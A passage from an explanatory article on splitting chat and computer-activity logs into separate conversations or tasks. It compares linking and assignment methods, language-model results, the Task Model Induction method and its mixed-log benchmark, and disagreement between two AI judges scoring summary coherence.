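| Elsner and Charniak's model | – | 0.514 | 0.155 |
| One neural network | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.362 |
| Ten networks, keeping every link | 0.712 | 0.625 | 0.334 |
| Ten networks, keeping unanimous links | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.380 |

Linking each message to the one before it relies only on the contiguity assumption. About a third of the links are right, but together the links join the whole channel into one conversation, so the method recovers no conversation exactly.

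Keeping every link that any of ten networks proposed barely changed the score for links, but the extra links lowered overlap from 0.756 to 0.625. Kummerfeld and colleagues point out that a single link can merge two conversations.

The same thing can happen in the train and expenses log. Eight links are enough to group its actions correctly: 1–2, 2–5, 5–7 and 7–10 for the train, 3–4, 4–9 and 9–12 for the expenses, and 6–11 for the backup. Suppose the method links action 5, selecting a train, to action 4 instead of action 2. Actions 5, 7 and 10 are then grouped with the expense claim, and the ARI falls from 1 to 0.36.

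An assign-to-task method could make the same mistake with action 5 and still place actions 7 and 10 correctly, because it compares them with the whole train booking. It would then misplace only one action and score 0.68. But it would also treat action 5 as part of the expense claim when placing later actions, so it could add other train actions to the claim by mistake.

Neither approach can realistically score perfectly, because people also disagree about which messages belong together. Before Kummerfeld and colleagues resolved their annotators' differences, the conversations the annotators marked in the test set matched exactly with an F-measure of only 0.495. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others came from ambiguous cases, such as whether a message continued a conversation or started a new one between the same two people.

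### Language models on the same chats

In *Disentangling Approaches to Conversation Disentanglement*, Pal, Leuski and colleagues found that GPT-4o performed poorly without extra training. A smaller version they trained on examples reached 74.4% on links, about the same as the best result in the table above.

In *Rethinking Dialogue Disentanglement for LLMs via Dialogue-Level Assignment and Subsequent Context*, Takada and Mori (2026) asked the model which conversation a new message joined, rather than which message it answered. They showed the model the conversations it had found so far and the next 50 messages. With this approach, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an ARI of 0.922 and an F-measure of 0.613 for exact conversations. The best earlier results were 0.811 and about 0.52.

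This looks like strong evidence for assigning items to groups rather than linking them, but the best method varied among Takada and Mori's open-source models. A more recent comparison also suggests that the choice of model matters. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same 5,000 test messages in October 2026. The scores below are F-measures that compare each true conversation with the most similar predicted one.

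| Model | Link to a message | Link, with later messages shown | Join a conversation | Join, with later messages shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.893 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.841 | 0.845 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and the smaller Gemma model did better with links, while the larger Gemma model did slightly better when it chose a conversation. Developers of a summarizer should therefore probably test both methods with the model they plan to use.

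The layout of the chat also matters. Takada and colleagues used one language model to repeatedly revise the prompt for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The best hand-written prompt averaged 0.575 across seven scores, and the best revised prompt averaged 0.687, mostly because it presented the chat differently, for example by listing the participants in each conversation. Revising only the instructions helped less and sometimes not at all. But the revised layouts did not reliably help Gemma-4-12B, so a layout that works for one model may not work for another.

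These results may not carry over fully to action logs. About 48% of the Ubuntu messages name the person they address, a cue that clicks and commands lack. The conversations are also public, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

The distance between related events is a bigger problem. Takada and colleagues found that 99% of replies in the Ubuntu chats answer one of the previous 49 messages, so a model that sees the last 50 almost always sees the message being answered. In the recorded work sessions described earlier, people produced about one event every three seconds, so fifty events would cover only about two and a half minutes. People at the investment company spent 11.5 minutes at a time on one piece of work. A method for action logs therefore has to condense the events first or keep a description of each earlier task.

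Resumed threads also seem harder for language models than direct replies. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) compared how several models and people linked remarks in conversations between high school students. The models agreed well with people on closely paired remarks, such as a question and its answer. Agreement was among the lowest when a speaker continued an earlier idea, particularly after someone had interrupted with a word like "yeah". Continuing an earlier idea is similar to returning to a task after working on something else.

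### Assigning activities to tasks

Task Model Induction (TMI), which Jiang and colleagues presented in August 2026, is the most thoroughly tested method for assigning computer actions to tasks. Its input is a recording of mouse and keyboard events with screenshots.

TMI first works out what each event did, a stage called grounding. A model that can read images uses the screenshots before and after the event to infer its immediate purpose and the application and item involved. The model is instructed to use only visible evidence and to write "not sure" when the screen does not show enough.

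A language model then groups the events in two passes. In the first, it works backward, as described earlier, to form semantic actions, each of which makes one meaningful change. In the second, it works forward to combine semantic actions into activities. An activity starts when the person adopts a local objective and lasts until they achieve it, give it up or replace it. The model works forward because the preceding context shows when the person adopted the objective.

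Next, TMI assigns each activity to a task by comparing it with the task profiles described earlier. Each profile contains a summary of at most two sentences, a sentence about the latest activity, and a list of identifiers, such as project names. The instructions limit the list to about five identifiers, presumably because a long list would match almost any activity.

The final pass only merges tasks with the same objective, so it can rejoin a task that TMI split by mistake but can't separate tasks that were wrongly merged.

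Using profiles also greatly reduces the number of comparisons. An average recording has about 1,300 events, so a method that compared every pair would need about 844,000 judgments (1,300 × 1,299/2). TMI instead compares a much smaller number of activities with a handful of profiles.

Suppose TMI divides the train and expenses log into seven activities: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7, 8, 9, 10–11 and 12. Three concern the train, three concern the expenses and one concerns the chat. If TMI assigns all seven to the correct task, the ARI for the activities is 1. But activities 5–7 and 10–11 each contain a backup entry, which ends up in the train task, so the ARI for the 12 actions is only 0.67.

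Jiang and colleagues calculate ARI for activities. A perfect score would mean that TMI had put every activity under the right task, but an activity could still contain a stray action from another activity.

For coding agents, TMI skips the grounding and grouping stages and treats each tool call and its result as one activity. This should largely keep activities from mixing tasks, although a single command can still serve two tasks.

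### The test on 126 mixed logs

To test TMI, Jiang and colleagues needed logs that contained several tasks and for which they knew which task each action belonged to. They made these logs from recordings by Wang and colleagues, in which each person did one assigned task. For each log, they chose between 2 and 15 recordings of different tasks, cut each recording into two, three or four segments, and shuffled all the segments together. They made three logs for each combination of number of recordings and number of segments per recording, or 14 × 3 × 3 = 126 in total.

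| Segments per recording | Mean ARI | Average error in the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.64 |
| All logs | 0.974 | 0.48 |

The scores fell only slightly as the tasks became more fragmented. They also stayed high with many tasks, averaging 0.952 for 15 tasks in four segments each. The lowest average, 0.902, was for three tasks in four segments, but each of these averages comes from only three logs.

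The table has no baseline, so it doesn't show how much a simpler method would have achieved. It is possible to estimate the score of a perfect contiguous summarizer, which finds every boundary between segments but never reconnects a task. If K tasks each have d segments of equal length, and the log is long, its ARI is approximately

(K − 1) / (K(d + 1)/2 − 1).

For 15 tasks in four segments, this gives 14/36.5, or about 0.38. TMI's score of 0.952 is therefore good evidence that it reconnects tasks after interruptions. It remains unknown whether TMI needs all its stages to do so. A single prompt to a strong language model, or a program that matches file names, might score nearly as well.

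The method of Jiang and colleagues has no obvious rival to compare it with. The method of de Leoni and colleagues, for example, needs to know which actions complete a routine, and it keeps each run of the log unbroken. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, but no independent replication of their test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The way Wang and colleagues built their logs probably made some of the tasks easier to separate. They hired 48 people for 16 tasks, three for each task, so a log that mixes different tasks also mixes different people's computers. A user name in a file path or a different set of browser tabs could show that two activities came from different recordings. These clues would be missing if one person switched between tasks on one computer.

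In another respect, the logs may be harder than real ones. The shuffling could change the order of a task's segments, so the end of a task could come before its beginning. A task with four segments has a one in 24 chance of staying in its original order.

Task switches were also less frequent than in the office study described earlier. A log of 15 tasks, each split into four segments, has 60 segments and 59 boundaries between them. On average, three of these boundaries join segments of the same task, which leaves 56 switches. Fifteen recordings of 68 minutes last 17 hours, so even these logs have a switch only about every 18 minutes.

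### Short detours and mixed activities

The test's most important limit is that every segment had to contain at least ten activities. Jiang and colleagues explain that shorter segments would not be realistic, but the median task switch in the original recordings was only five semantic actions long. Each activity contains at least one semantic action, so even the shortest test segment was at least twice as long as the median switch. The test therefore gives little evidence about detours like the reply to Sam.

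For the original recordings, Jiang and colleagues had the model GPT-5.5 check whether each objective in TMI's hierarchies covered activities with one recognizable purpose. 87.4% of the objectives passed where there was no error correction, exploration or other disruption, compared with 79.1% where task switching took up more than a third of the activity. This suggests that real task switches do make TMI's grouping less accurate, although the difference is moderate.

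Some errors occur before TMI assigns anything to a task. Jiang and colleagues traced failures in about 6% of the objectives to mistakes in grouping events, mainly activities that combined two intentions. An average recording had 19.5 objectives, so this is roughly one failure per recording. The two intentions may sometimes belong to the same task, and then the activity doesn't wrongly merge tasks. Otherwise, the mistake persists because no later stage splits activities. TMI might be improved by comparing the semantic actions within an activity with the task profiles, and splitting the activity if its actions match different tasks.

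Jiang and colleagues also checked the labels at 1,000 places in the mixed logs where TMI had made a decision. They report that these places yielded 1,107 labels, but the counts in their error table add up to 1,000, and the percentages match that total. The table lists 129 errors (12.9%). If there were 1,107 labels, 107 are missing from the table, and the true error rate could be anywhere from 11.7% to 21.3%, depending on how many of those were wrong.

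The 129 errors in the table also include the cases of personal browsing mentioned earlier, which TMI arguably classified correctly. Jiang and colleagues call these cases unresolvable in principle because nothing in the log connects the browsing to the assigned task. Without them, the table would list about 106 errors.

Inserting short detours of known length into recordings from one person would be more informative. The interrupted sessions in *FOCAL* come closer to this, but the interruption is always a visit to YouTube. A better test would vary the detour's length from one action to 20 and report how often the method kept the detour separate and how often it reconnected the task on either side.

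### When two AI judges disagree

When there is no answer key, researchers often ask a language model to judge the steps in a summary. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One check was coherence, meaning that the activities in a step serve one recognizable objective, so a step that wrongly merges two tasks should fail.

The judges checked TMI, summaries made with Wang and colleagues' method, and task descriptions that a language model wrote in a single pass:

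| Method | Coherent, according to GPT-5.5 | Coherent, according to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Single-pass description | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| TMI | 85.7% | 97.2% |

The judges' results differ most for Wang and colleagues' method, which produced more than 100 steps per recording. GPT-5.5 counted an average of about 37 incoherent steps per recording, while Claude Sonnet 5 counted about seven. The method placed last according to GPT-5.5 and second according to Claude Sonnet 5.

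Claude Sonnet 5 covered only 35 of the 38 recordings for this method, but the missing three can't explain the gap. If every step in them had failed, its figure would still have been about 86%, assuming the recordings had similar numbers of steps.

The judges agreed much more closely on whether those steps began and ended in sensible places. GPT-5.5 passed 64.3% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 60.7%. The judges seem to differ mainly in what they accept as a single objective. A strict judge might fail a step that includes both editing a report and looking up a figure for it, while a lenient one might accept both as work on the report.

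The human reviews were inconclusive. Two people checked TMI's output for 20 of the recordings and agreed on 85% of their yes-or-no judgments, but most of the answers were yes, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.48. They did not review the steps from Wang and colleagues' method, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate on those steps.

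Coherence checks can also favour vague summaries, because broader labels could raise a summarizer's score even if they made its steps less useful. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of TMI that worked out the objectives and the procedure in one pass. It produced 8.6 objectives per recording, compared with 19.5 for the full version. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 99.1% of these objectives passed the coherence check, and all of them passed with Claude Sonnet 5. Jiang and colleagues explain that the broader objectives included awkward stretches of work, such as repairs and renewed setup after a switch, which the full version listed separately.

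For now, a coherence score from one AI judge is weak evidence that a summary has no wrong merges. Mixed logs with an answer key are a better test, because a program can count the wrongly joined pairs without a definition of a coherent objective.
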